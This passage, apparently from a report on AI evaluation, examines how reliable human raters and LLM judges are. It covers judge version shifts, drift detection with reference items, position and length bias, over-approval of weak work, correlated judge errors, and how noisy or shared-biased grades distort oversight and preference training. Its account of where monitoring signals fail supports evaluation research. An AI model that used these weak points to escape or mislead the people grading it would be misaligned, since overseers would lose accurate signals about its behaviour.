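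The school test with 1,329 raters had a similar system. Pre-scored answers made up 5% of the work and looked like any other answer, so raters couldn't take extra care over them. A second rater also independently scored 15% of the answers. Double scoring shows when one rater has drifted from the others, but only the pre-scored answers can show when all the raters have drifted together. Organisers may retrain or dismiss a rater who does badly on pre-scored answers, or regrade the rater's recent work, according to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*.

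### Standards that change as people see more outputs

All this assumes that the original standard was right and that departures from it are errors, but people who grade AI outputs often start without a settled standard. The clinic manager might start by checking whether each answer recommends a decision, then notice after twenty answers that none of them mentions cost, and begin checking for that too. The standard is now better, but the first twenty grades don't reflect it.

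People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also form and revise those criteria by looking at outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this criteria drift. Teachers do something similar when they update a marking scheme to cover common errors and then regrade earlier work. Because the criteria depend on the outputs people have seen, replacing the model that produces them can change the criteria. The paper therefore suggests that users may need to regrade earlier work or rethink their criteria whenever the outputs change.

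Revisions to grading criteria are not always improvements. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts and ordinary users were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability after they saw outputs, and mentioned some other themes less. The paper raises the possibility that they were reacting to those particular outputs instead of discovering what they wanted. That is a serious risk when the defect is wrong focus, because people who build their criteria from the outputs can see poor formatting but may never think of a consideration the outputs leave out.

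An evaluator can guard against shifting criteria by asking people to write down the goal and what will decide the grade before they see any outputs, and to give a reason for each later change.

### When a provider replaces an LLM judge

An LLM judge doesn't get tired or learn from the outputs it grades. If the model and prompt stay fixed, its standard does too, apart from variation between repeat runs. But the developer often uses the judge through another company's service, and that company can update or withdraw the model.

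*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of LLM essay graders, found that moving to a newer version from the same model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. Some of the shift may come from the provider's serving software rather than the model. One version became unavailable during the study. Regrading the same 20 essays was enough to catch four of the five shifts in the audit, so even a small reference set is worth having.

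A newer judge can be more lenient than the version it replaces, though people often expect it to be stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine learning proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient. The new Gemma was stricter on specially constructed test items, but the difference was smaller on the proposals.

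The new Mistral model was also more lenient on average, but its bigger problem was that it gave 93% of the proposals the same score. A developer keeping the top 30 of every 100 proposals would have to choose at least 23 of them from that tie, even if all the other proposals scored higher. Switching versions changed 59% of the selected proposals, compared with about 70% if the 30% had been picked at random.

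The research institute Ai2 uses LLM judges to score some tasks on the public leaderboard for AstaBench, its benchmark of AI agents for scientific research. *AstaBench update* (2026) reports that providers retired two of these judges and Ai2 replaced them with newer models from the same families, as the providers recommended. Scores stayed comparable on ScholarQA-CS2, one of the literature tasks, but the new judge was notably stricter on End-to-End Discovery, where agents carry out a whole research project.

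Ai2 says the new judge more reliably penalises fabricated results and placeholder code. If so, the old scores were too high and the stricter judge is more valid. But comparing the new scores with the old ones would still have been unfair, because recent agents would have been graded more strictly than agents from the year before. Ai2 therefore updated the leaderboard with re-scored results for both tasks. That is the cleanest solution, but it requires the developer to have kept the old outputs.

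### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

A company that monitors a live product can't regrade everything each time a score drops. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, offers a way to tell whether the judge or the system has changed. A cheap LLM judge scores every output, and a stronger, more expensive one scores a sample of them. One alarm sounds if the sample suggests that quality has fallen. A second alarm uses reference items to watch the strong judge itself, in four steps:

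1. Before monitoring starts, the developer sets aside a fixed group of outputs that people have already scored. Li's main setup has 200.
2. The strong judge scores all of them, and the developer records the average gap between its scores and the human scores. This is the baseline gap. It needn't be zero, because a judge may always have been a little stricter than people.
3. During monitoring, the current version of the judge regrades one randomly chosen reference item after every fifth new output.
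4. The developer compares each new gap with the baseline and keeps a running total of the evidence that the judge has changed.

The reference items and their human scores never change, so any change in the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from a change in the judge, not a decline in the product.

The fourth step is difficult because an ordinary significance test has a 5% error rate only if the developer runs it once. If the developer runs it after every observation and stops at the first alarm, small chance movements have many opportunities to trigger one. Li applied a common test of this kind to data in which nothing had changed, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs.

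Li's alternative works like a series of fair bets. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the judge has become stricter. Each reference item multiplies the gambler's money by:

1 + stake × (baseline gap − current gap)

Li rescales the gaps to run from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the judge matches the human score. The gambler may use earlier gaps to set the stake but must set it before seeing the next gap. If the judge hasn't changed, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so no strategy makes money on average. In such a game, the gambler's chance of ever turning 1 unit into 100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the game lasts. This result, Ville's inequality, is why the developer can check the total after every item.

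Li runs two bets on each quality the judge scores, one that the judge has become stricter and one that it has become more lenient. With five qualities there are ten bets, and the alarm sounds when any of them reaches 100. The total risk of a false alarm is at most 10 × 1/100, or 10%.

Suppose the baseline gap is 0.5, the stake is 1, and the judge starts scoring everything 0.2 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Rescaling halves that drop to 0.1, so the gap falls to 0.4 and each reference item multiplies the money by 1.1. The money passes 100 after 49 reference items, by which time the system has produced about 245 new outputs.

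If only one alarm sounds, Li's rule attributes the change to whatever that alarm monitors. If both sound, it attributes the change to the judge, provided that the judge alarm sounded first or within a set number of outputs after the quality alarm. The rule must allow for this delay because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores and can set off the quality alarm first.

Li tested the method on ratings of chatbot replies and of summaries, with 60 runs for each condition.

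| Change | Chatbot replies | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly more lenient judge, correctly detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter judge, wrongly blamed on the system (allowance of 50 outputs) | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| Stricter judge, wrongly blamed on the system (allowance of 300 outputs) | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Worse system only, correctly detected | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

The lenient judge was a different Gemini model, and the strict judge was the original model with instructions to reserve the top score for flawless work. Detecting the lenient judge took a median of about 500 outputs. The method detected the lenient judge in 7% of runs when there were only 50 reference items and one was regraded after every twentieth output. The full setup costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge grade everything.

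These results are good, but the method blames only the judge when both the judge and the system have changed. This was the case in half of the runs with a stricter judge, so a developer could receive a verdict that counts as correct and still not know that the system had got worse. Li accepts this because nobody can trust the quality alarm until the judge has a new baseline.

The method also tracks the average gap, so it can miss a change in how a judge interprets the criterion. When the two Gemini models graded chatbot replies for correctness, their average scores differed by less than 0.01, but they gave the same score to only 70% of the replies. Some of that disagreement may be noise between runs. A developer can look for such changes by also counting and reading the reference items whose grades changed.

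### How much of a rise in failures comes from the judge

If a developer knows when the judge changed, a simpler calculation is enough. Suppose the old judge failed 40 of 200 reference items. The new judge changes 24 items from pass to fail and 4 from fail to pass, so it fails 60. The failure rate on the same work therefore rises from 20% to 30%. Over the same period, the failure rate among the system's everyday outputs rises from 20% to 31%.

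rise in everyday failures = rise due to the judge + rise due to the outputs

11 points = 10 points + 1 point

Without the reference items, the developer would probably blame the system for all 11 points.

The judge's shift is unlikely to be due to chance. If each of the 28 changed grades had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 4 would occur about twice in 10,000 tries. The size of the shift is less certain, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 15 points. If the everyday failure rates come from 1,000 outputs in each period, the part due to the outputs could be anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 7. There is therefore little reason to think the system got worse, but the evidence doesn't prove that it is unchanged.

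It also doesn't show which judge was right. The developer can find out by having people grade the 28 items without seeing either judge's verdict. If the graders fail most of the 24 items that the new judge failed, the old judge was too lenient and the earlier failure rate was too low.

The subtraction works only if switching judges changes the failure rate on current outputs as much as it does on the reference items. Suppose the new judge is stricter than the old one only about overconfidence, and all 24 new failures are among the 60 reference items that make firm predictions, which is 40% of those items. The effect on current outputs then depends on what share of them make firm predictions. The table assumes that changes from fail to pass still take 2 points off the failure rate.

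| Current outputs with firm predictions | Rise due to the judge | Rise due to the outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30%, as in the reference items | 12 − 2 = 10 points | 1 point |
| 5% | 2 − 2 = 0 points | 11 points |
| 60% | 24 − 2 = 22 points | −11 points |

Results on the reference items can therefore stay the same whether the system has barely changed, become much worse or become much better. This mismatch becomes more likely as the items age, because developers keep changing their systems and users keep making new requests.

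If the old judge is still available, the developer can avoid the problem by having the old and new judges grade the same sample of current outputs. If it isn't, people can grade a fresh sample, and the developer can add those outputs to the reference set. These people's standards may have drifted since they graded the original items, so they should also regrade some of those without seeing their earlier scores.

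## LLM judges compared with humans and with themselves

An LLM judge can grade the same answer differently from one run to the next, even with the same model and instructions. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so two runs can follow different reasoning and reach different verdicts. Evaluators should measure how consistent a judge's grades are across repeated runs before measuring how well they match human grades.

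### Grading the same material three times

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three LLM judges grade the same material three times with identical prompts and settings. On the SummaC benchmark, the judges decided whether a summary contradicted its article. On MT-Bench, they compared conversations with two chatbots and chose the better one or declared a tie. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

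| Judge | With itself, SummaC | With itself, MT-Bench | With people, MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

Even Qwen3-32B, the most consistent of the three models, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. When three runs are not unanimous, at least two of the three pairs differ, so any two of its runs disagreed, on average, on at least about 26% of the conversations. Human judges agreed with each other on MT-Bench with an alpha of 0.48. Each person graded a given conversation only once, so we can't tell whether people would have been more consistent with themselves than the models were.

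These open-weight models date from 2024 and 2025, and some newer judges are much more consistent. In the MAWILE audit, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its verdict on 2.3% of repeats. The tasks were different, so the improvement may not be due entirely to better models.

### Why repeatable grades can still be wrong

Setting the temperature to zero makes most LLM judges more repeatable because the model then always chooses the most probable next word. Fixing the random seed has a similar effect because the model makes the same random choices each time. Neither setting makes the judge better at recognizing a good answer.

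Suppose a judge passes the vague clinic answer in 60% of runs and fails it in 40%. Two runs then agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). At zero temperature, the judge might pass the answer every time. It would then give the same wrong verdict in every run, and the evaluator could no longer see the 60–40 split.

Haldar and Hockenmaier tested this on SummaC. Their measure, balanced accuracy, averages a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and on inconsistent ones.

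| Judge | One ordinary run, on average | Random choice switched off | Majority of three runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

They conclude that switching off random sampling harms performance, but the drops are no larger than the usual variation between runs. It is safer to conclude that switching it off made the judges repeatable but no more accurate. Taking the majority verdict from three runs helped a little, probably because it cancelled some occasional mistakes.

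A judge that always preferred the first of two answers would also be perfectly repeatable. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 LLM judges and found severe position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or second, alongside high consistency between repeats. According to a summary by the evaluation company LayerLens, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3 8B. Two judges showed the bias despite consistency of 0.95 or higher. Evaluators can detect position bias by showing each pair in both orders and checking whether the verdict changes.

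### Agreement with people, criterion by criterion

Percent agreement makes LLM judges look better than they are. In *Reliability without Validity*, percent agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than Cohen's kappa. Judges' rankings also shifted by up to 14 places between benchmarks, so a judge that agrees well with people on one task may do badly on another.

Agreement can vary just as much within a single study. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 score job application messages, funny phrases built from sets of initials, and images that people had made to match a target. Three people also scored 54 submissions for each task. The average correlation was 0.298 between two people and 0.301 between GPT-5 and people, which the researchers interpret as similar agreement.

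These averages are not comparable, because the human figure compares one person with another, while the GPT-5 figure compares the model with the average of three people. That average contains less noise, so it is easier to agree with. If two people's scores correlate at *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the three-person average, and one more person of the same quality should correlate with it at

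√(*r* × reliability of the average)

For the messages, *r* is 0.28 and the average has a reliability of 0.54, so the expected correlation between another person's ratings and the average is √(0.28 × 0.54) = 0.39.

| Task | Two people | Another person with the average (expected) | GPT-5 with the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching an image | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Application message | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
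| Funny phrase | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

GPT-5 did somewhat better than a typical rater on images but only about half as well on the other two tasks. With 54 submissions, though, the 95% interval for the messages runs from about −0.10 to 0.42, so GPT-5 could still be as good as a person at grading them.

The image task had a visible target, while the other two relied on taste. Other studies also find lower agreement on criteria that involve choosing what matters. In *SocialPersona*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had people and GPT-5.5 grade chatbot recommendations based on a user's social media posts. Concreteness is a proxy for not being vague, and coverage of the user's interests is a rough proxy for focus.

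| Criterion | Agreement between people (alpha) | GPT-5.5 with people's average (correlation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluency | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Coverage of interests | 0.65 | 0.58 |

People and GPT-5.5 found the same criteria hard, although the comparison used only 30 responses. Experts grading summaries in SummEval had similar difficulty. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that the experts' agreement (alpha) was 0.80 on consistency with the article but 0.40 on relevance, meaning whether a summary captures the main points without unnecessary detail.

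The pattern has exceptions. Four legal experts reviewed 50 cases that an LLM judge had scored for *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark of appeal court judgments. Their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.71 for logical reasoning but only 0.45 for factual consistency, even though factual consistency seems easier to check.

Two LLM judges can also apply the same criterion very differently. In Gumus's tests of medical answers, one judge penalised 1% of answers for citing an irrelevant source, and another penalised 43%. Leaving out that penalty raised agreement between the judges from a kappa of 0.79 to 0.86. In a larger set of answers, the two judges flagged wording that did not match the certainty of the evidence at almost the same rate (26.3% and 27.7%). Most of these mismatches were overstatements, so the similar rates are mildly encouraging for using LLM judges to grade overconfidence,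 but no physician has yet checked the verdicts.

Scoring each criterion separately may also add little information. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examined LLM judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that compares chatbots, and found correlations above 0.93 between scores on most criteria, which suggests a strong halo effect.

### Rewarding the literal answer

In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), the judge comes close to missing the goal in the sense used here. Five models each wrote one sentence on what a speaker in an interview was trying to express, and were told not to merely repeat or summarise the speaker's words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored the sentences, and three people rated each sentence in a subset of 60.

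One speaker exclaimed, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the speaker was astonished. People gave this 4.89 out of 5 on average, but the judge gave it the equivalent of 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not explicitly mentioned astonishment. Another speaker said little more than "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. People gave this 2.22, but the judge gave it full marks.

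The judge also gave 59 of the 60 sentences the top score for coherence, so those scores barely distinguished between them. Its overall ranking of the five models correlated with the human ranking at 0.60, but a correlation that high is common by chance with only five models.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the instructions. People graded whether a sentence captured the speaker's meaning, while the LLM judge used ready-made definitions of faithfulness, correctness and coherence from Amazon's evaluation service. A rubric that explicitly allowed reasonable inference might have brought their grades closer together.

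### Why matching one person is a low bar

Developers often defend an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with experts as well as experts agree with each other. For example, Gumus reports that the LLM jury for MedHELM, a benchmark of 121 medical tasks, agreed with clinicians at an intraclass correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians.

When clinicians agree this little, each one's grades are noisy. By the ceiling formula used for LMCA, a judge that applied the clinicians' common standard perfectly would correlate with one clinician at about √0.43 = 0.66. If MedHELM's figure of 0.47 compares the jury with individual clinicians, the jury agrees with a clinician slightly better than another clinician typically does, but falls well short of that ceiling. If it compares the jury with an average of clinicians, the ceiling is higher. The jury also had the advantage of combining several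 models' scores.

A judge's agreement with people can also come from the easy cases. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could replace people in checking BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be more acceptable than the other. A separate group of people judged, by majority, that 5.5% of the pairs were flawed.

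| Checker | Agreement with the majority | Share of flawed pairs found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Panel of three LLM judges | 94.9% | 11% |
| A checker that never objects | 94.5% | 0% |

The 5.5% explains the last row. The LLM panel agreed with the majority more often than one person did, mainly because it rarely flagged anything. It would be a poor replacement for that person in a search for flawed pairs. Even good agreement on the flawed pairs wouldn't rule out a bias that people and models share.

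### Approving weak research proposals

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested in *SoundnessBench* whether LLM judges can reject research plans whose experiments would not properly test their hypothesis. They took 1,099 machine learning papers submitted to the ICLR conference and had a model extract each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, without the results. They labelled each proposal sound or weak based on the soundness scores that reviewers had given the full paper, and left out papers whose scores were middling or whose reviewers disagreed.

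They asked 12 models for a normal assessment, then told them to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong.

| Judge and prompt | Sound proposals approved | Weak proposals approved | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 12 models, normal | 91.8% | 74.0% | 17.8 points |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 16.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, normal | 97.2% | 71.8% | 25.4 points |
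| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 66.4% | 27.8% | 38.6 points |
| GPT-5.4, normal | 74.6% | 35.4% | 39.2 points |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

On average, the strict prompt made models reject far more proposals, both sound and weak, but the gap between the two rejection rates hardly changed. The prompt helped Claude Opus 4.6 but made GPT-5.4 useless as a filter, so an evaluator can't assume that a stricter prompt will improve a judge.

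The trade-off also depends on how many proposals are sound. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are sound. With the normal prompt, the average model approves about 18 of them and 59 weak ones. With the strict prompt, it approves about 7 sound proposals and 16 weak ones. The share of approved proposals that are sound rises only from 24% to 31%, and the model rejects 11 more sound proposals.

The reviewers had seen each paper's results, which might have made their labels unfair to the models. To check, Ho and colleagues had machine learning researchers label 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals the researchers considered unsound. Only one researcher labelled each proposal, so the study doesn't show how well people agree on this task.

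The models can detect obvious faults. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The models may give too little weight to subtler faults, even when they detect them. One proposal was for a more efficient system but listed no measure of efficiency. GPT-5.4 flagged this omission but still rated the proposal as sound.

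LLM judges also over-approve work other than research plans. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, 14 models graded feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written at secondary school level. The paper reports that they accepted more than 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. The models in both studies are older than today's best, but newer models also scored near chance on the research proposals in TASTE.

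### Length and family resemblance

Judges may favour longer answers, but a correlation between length and score doesn't prove this bias, because longer answers are sometimes better. In SoundnessBench, a rule based only on the length of a proposal approved 63.3% of the sound ones and 41.5% of the weak ones, a gap of 21.8 percentage points, which is wider than the average model's. To measure length bias, an evaluator would need to pad answers without improving them and check whether their scores rise.

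Testing for own-family bias, a preference for text from models related to the judge, requires a similar comparison. On a five-point scale, GPT-5 scored the work that Morabito and colleagues' participants produced with GPT models 0.33 points higher than people did, and the work they produced with Claude models 0.15 points higher. The difference of 0.18 points suggests some favouritism but could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). GPT-5's scores also correlated less strongly with people's scores for the GPT work (0.18) than for the Claude work (0.48).

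Studies that use only one family of judges cannot detect this bias. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that 15 used a single family, including 10 that used only GPT models.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a procedure for deciding, yes or no, whether a judge is good enough to replace people, which a correlation doesn't show. Suppose Ruth, Omar and a third judge, Lena, are grading answers for vagueness.

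1. All three people and the LLM judge grade the same outputs. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three people and 50 to 100 outputs.
2. The evaluator sets Ruth's grades aside and, for each output, checks whether Ruth or the LLM agrees better with Omar and Lena.
3. The evaluator calculates how often the LLM does at least as well as Ruth, and how often Ruth does at least as well as the LLM. Ties count for both.
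4. A significance test checks whether the LLM's share is higher than Ruth's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the time and money that the LLM saves, and is larger when it replaces experts than when it replaces crowdworkers.
5. The evaluator repeats this for Omar and Lena, correcting for the number of tests.
6. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of the people.

For example, the LLM might do better than Ruth on 10 of 100 answers, worse on 14 and equally well on 76. The LLM then does at least as well as Ruth on 86% of the answers, and Ruth does at least as well as the LLM on 90%. With an allowance of 20 points, the LLM's share only has to be clearly above 70%, so it counts as beating Ruth. The LLM's average share across all the people is its average advantage probability, which evaluators can use to compare LLM judges.

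Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs and four ways of prompting them on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of LLM and prompting method passed. This is only modest evidence for any particular judge, because they tried many combinations on each dataset.

The test has a serious weakness when defects are rare. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena each flag 10 of 100 answers as vague, and any two people share five flags, as Ruth and Omar did in the earlier example. All three people could share three flags. An LLM that never flags anything ties with Ruth on the 90 answers she passes. The results for the other ten are as follows.

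| Answers that Ruth flags | Number | Who agrees better with Omar and Lena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both Omar and Lena also flag | 3 | Ruth |
| Only one of them also flags | 4 | Tie |
| Neither of them flags | 3 | The LLM |

The LLM and Ruth both have a share of 97%, and the same happens with Omar and Lena. The LLM passes the test easily even though it finds none of the vague answers. Evaluators screening for rare defects should use the modified version of the test that Calderon and colleagues propose for unbalanced grades. Reporting positive agreement would also expose the problem.

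### How many human grades are enough

Many studies have too few human grades to check an LLM judge carefully. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies, which used a median of three experts, just enough for the alternative annotator test. Thirteen of the studies used none. In *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*, Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025) describe a similar shortage for old programming languages such as COBOL, which have few remaining experts. They warn of a circular process in which developers use unchecked judges to assess models, and they introduce a framework for checking judges against a small number of human grades.

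The number of outputs that both a person and the LLM must grade depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The figures below come from the standard formula for a proportion and assume that outputs are chosen at random and one in ten has the defect.

| What the evaluator wants to estimate | Outputs needed |
| --- | --- |
| Percent agreement of about 80%, to within 10 points | About 60 |
| Percent agreement of about 80%, to within 5 points | About 250 |
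| Share of defects found, if about half, to within 10 points | About 960 |

The last number is so large because only defective outputs count toward the judge's detection rate. A random sample of 100 would contain about ten defective outputs, and if the judge caught five of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 24% to 76%. Adding outputs already suspected of the defect reduces the work, but those may be easier for the judge to catch than ordinary cases.

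One human grade per output is enough to measure how often the judge agrees with people, but measuring how often people agree with each other requires two people to grade at least some of the same outputs. The grades must also come from the setting where the judge will be used. According to the multilingual review, some researchers checked a judge against people in English and then trusted it in other languages, although one study found that agreement fell for Bengali and Odia.

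### Why several LLM judges can count as fewer than two

Adding more LLM judges looks like a cheap substitute for human grades, but their errors are often correlated. If *n* judges are equally accurate and the correlation between any two judges' errors is *c*, averaging their scores reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent judges:

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

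| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | Unlimited judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

With a correlation of 0.6, a panel of any size is worth less than two independent judges. Rao and Callison-Burch found that LLM judges nearly always repeated another model's confident errors, which suggests that correlations can be very high. In the study of paired sentences, the panel of three LLM judges was no better than one person at identifying flawed pairs after accounting for false alarms, partly because each model missed so many of them.

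Choosing judges from different companies may help. Apollo Research (2026) compared models that score severity and found that Anthropic's models gave very similar judgements to one another. It also found that averaging two cheap models often beat a single run of an expensive one. But the reference scores came from a process that used several models, so they may share some of the judges' errors.

Majority voting doesn't solve the problem when most judges miss the same faults. AICET found that it helped only slightly, and proposed letting a minority of judges veto an output instead. A minority veto suits judges that approve too much, although it also rejects more good outputs.

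Agreement between judges can even be evidence against their shared verdict. Balasubramanian's *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* considers judges who tend to agree when the true answer is "no" and disagree when it is "yes". This could happen if two judges both mistake short answers for vague ones but notice different signs of real vagueness. For example, they might behave as follows.

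| | Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer is vague | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| The answer is fine | 30% | 10% | 60% |

If the two judges are equally likely to be the one who flags alone, each grades 60% of vague answers and 65% of fine ones correctly. But if half of all answers are vague, an answer that both judges flag is 55% likely to be fine (30 / 55), while an answer that only one flags is 88% likely to be vague (70 / 80). A majority vote ignores this pattern because it treats the judges as independent. Balasubramanian's method accounts for the dependence between judges when combining their verdicts. An evaluator with enough human grades could also estimate a table like this directly.

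## What unreliable grades do to oversight signals

A grade becomes an oversight signal when someone uses it to decide whether to trust, correct, release or further train an AI system. An unreliable judge can be good enough for one of these decisions and useless for another.

### Measurement: real relationships look weaker

Suppose a developer wants to know whether answers with better focus lead clinic managers to make better decisions. A judge grades focus with a reliability of 0.50, and an expert scores the decisions with a reliability of 0.80. Random errors in either measure weaken the correlation between them, by an amount that Charles Spearman worked out in 1904:

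observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation is 0.70, the developer will see a correlation of 0.70 × √(0.50 × 0.80) = 0.44. Focus actually accounts for 49% of the variation in decisions (0.70 squared) but appears to account for only 20%, so the developer may decide it isn't worth improving. A reliability of 0.50 is realistic. In a study by Han and colleagues, people rated models' interpretations of interview remarks, and a single rater's ratings had a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55.

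The developer can correct for the judge's unreliability by dividing 0.44 by √0.40, which gives 0.70, but this requires an accurate estimate of reliability. If the developer believes the judge's reliability is 0.30, the corrected correlation comes out too high, at 0.80. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) ran into this problem with short questionnaires, whose underestimated reliabilities inflated the corrected correlations. The correction can also produce correlations above 1, which are impossible.

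The formula also assumes the two sets of errors are unrelated. If the judge and the expert both favour a confident tone, and tone accounts for a fifth of the variance in each set of scores, the scores will correlate at 0.20 even if nothing else connects them.

### Flagging: most alarms can be false

Suppose a judge screens 1,000 answers, 5% of which are overconfident. It catches 60% of the overconfident answers and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

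| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overconfident | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 125 flags (24%) are right, mainly because sound answers are so common that even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms. If half the answers were overconfident, 86% of the same judge's flags would be right. A developer who tests a judge on a balanced set will therefore greatly overestimate the share of its flags that are right in everyday use.

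The flags are still useful for deciding what to read first. A person who reads the 125 flagged answers finds 30 overconfident ones, compared with about six in 125 answers chosen at random. But automatically rejecting flagged answers would discard three sound answers for every overconfident one, and treating the rest as safe would miss 40% of the overconfident answers.

The developer can also estimate how common the defect is:

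true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (12.5 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 5%, the correct answer. But the estimate is sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If the developer believes that rate is 8%, the estimate rises to 8.7%, and if the developer believes it is 12%, the estimate falls to 1.0%.

### Comparison: noisy labels multiply the work

Suppose people compare answers from two systems, and a random fraction *e* of their labels name the wrong winner. The observed result then moves towards an even split:

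observed share − 50% = (1 − 2*e*) × (true share − 50%)

To recover the true share, the evaluator has to divide by 1 − 2*e*, which also magnifies the sampling error. The number of comparisons needed for a given precision therefore grows as 1 / (1 − 2*e*)².

| Wrong labels | Observed share if one system truly wins 60% | Comparisons to estimate a near-even split to within 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
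| None | 60% | About 380 |
| 20% | 56% | About 1,070 |
| 40% | 52% | About 9,600 |

Going from 20% to 40% wrong labels multiplies the work by nine (0.6² / 0.2²). The 0.6 and 0.2 are values of 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the share of wrong labels, and the same term appears in training. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) studied a method that trains a language model directly on preference labels. They proved that a model with *d* adjustable parameters, trained on *n* comparisons, falls short of the best possible model by an amount at most proportional to √(*d*/*n*) / (1 − 2*e*). Their proof assumes that the errors are random and that the developer knows how common they are.

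Agreement between judges gives a rough estimate of *e*, the share of wrong labels. If every pair has a right answer and two judges err independently at the same rate, then (1 − 2*e*)² equals twice their agreement rate minus 1, which is kappa when the labels are evenly split. The number of comparisons needed is therefore inversely proportional to kappa. TASTE's researchers had a kappa of 0.06 before discussion, which corresponds to about 38% wrong labels and about 17 times as many comparisons as perfect labels would need.

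Public training data may be nearly as noisy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a large set of human preferences between chatbot replies, are noisy. But Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, cites 63% agreement between the dataset's researchers and its annotators. Under the assumptions above, that would imply that only about 25% of the labels are wrong. The two figures probably reflect different definitions of noise.

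### More labels don't remove a shared bias

These calculations all concern random error. Suppose instead that careful readers would prefer system A's cautious answers to system B's overconfident ones 60% of the time, but the available judges all favour confident answers and choose A only 45% of the time. With 100 labels, the evaluator's 95% interval runs from about 35% to 55%. With 10,000 labels, it runs from 44% to 46%, and the evaluator is almost certain that B is better, even though careful readers would prefer A.

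*On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a similar result for a standard reinforcement-learning method. Averaging over more attempts reduces the random error in each training step but not the error from a biased reward. In the paper's model, if errors are purely random and more spending can't push them below a certain floor, the best strategy is to buy the cheapest grades and average many of them. If the grades share a bias, that strategy would produce a very precise but wrong estimate.

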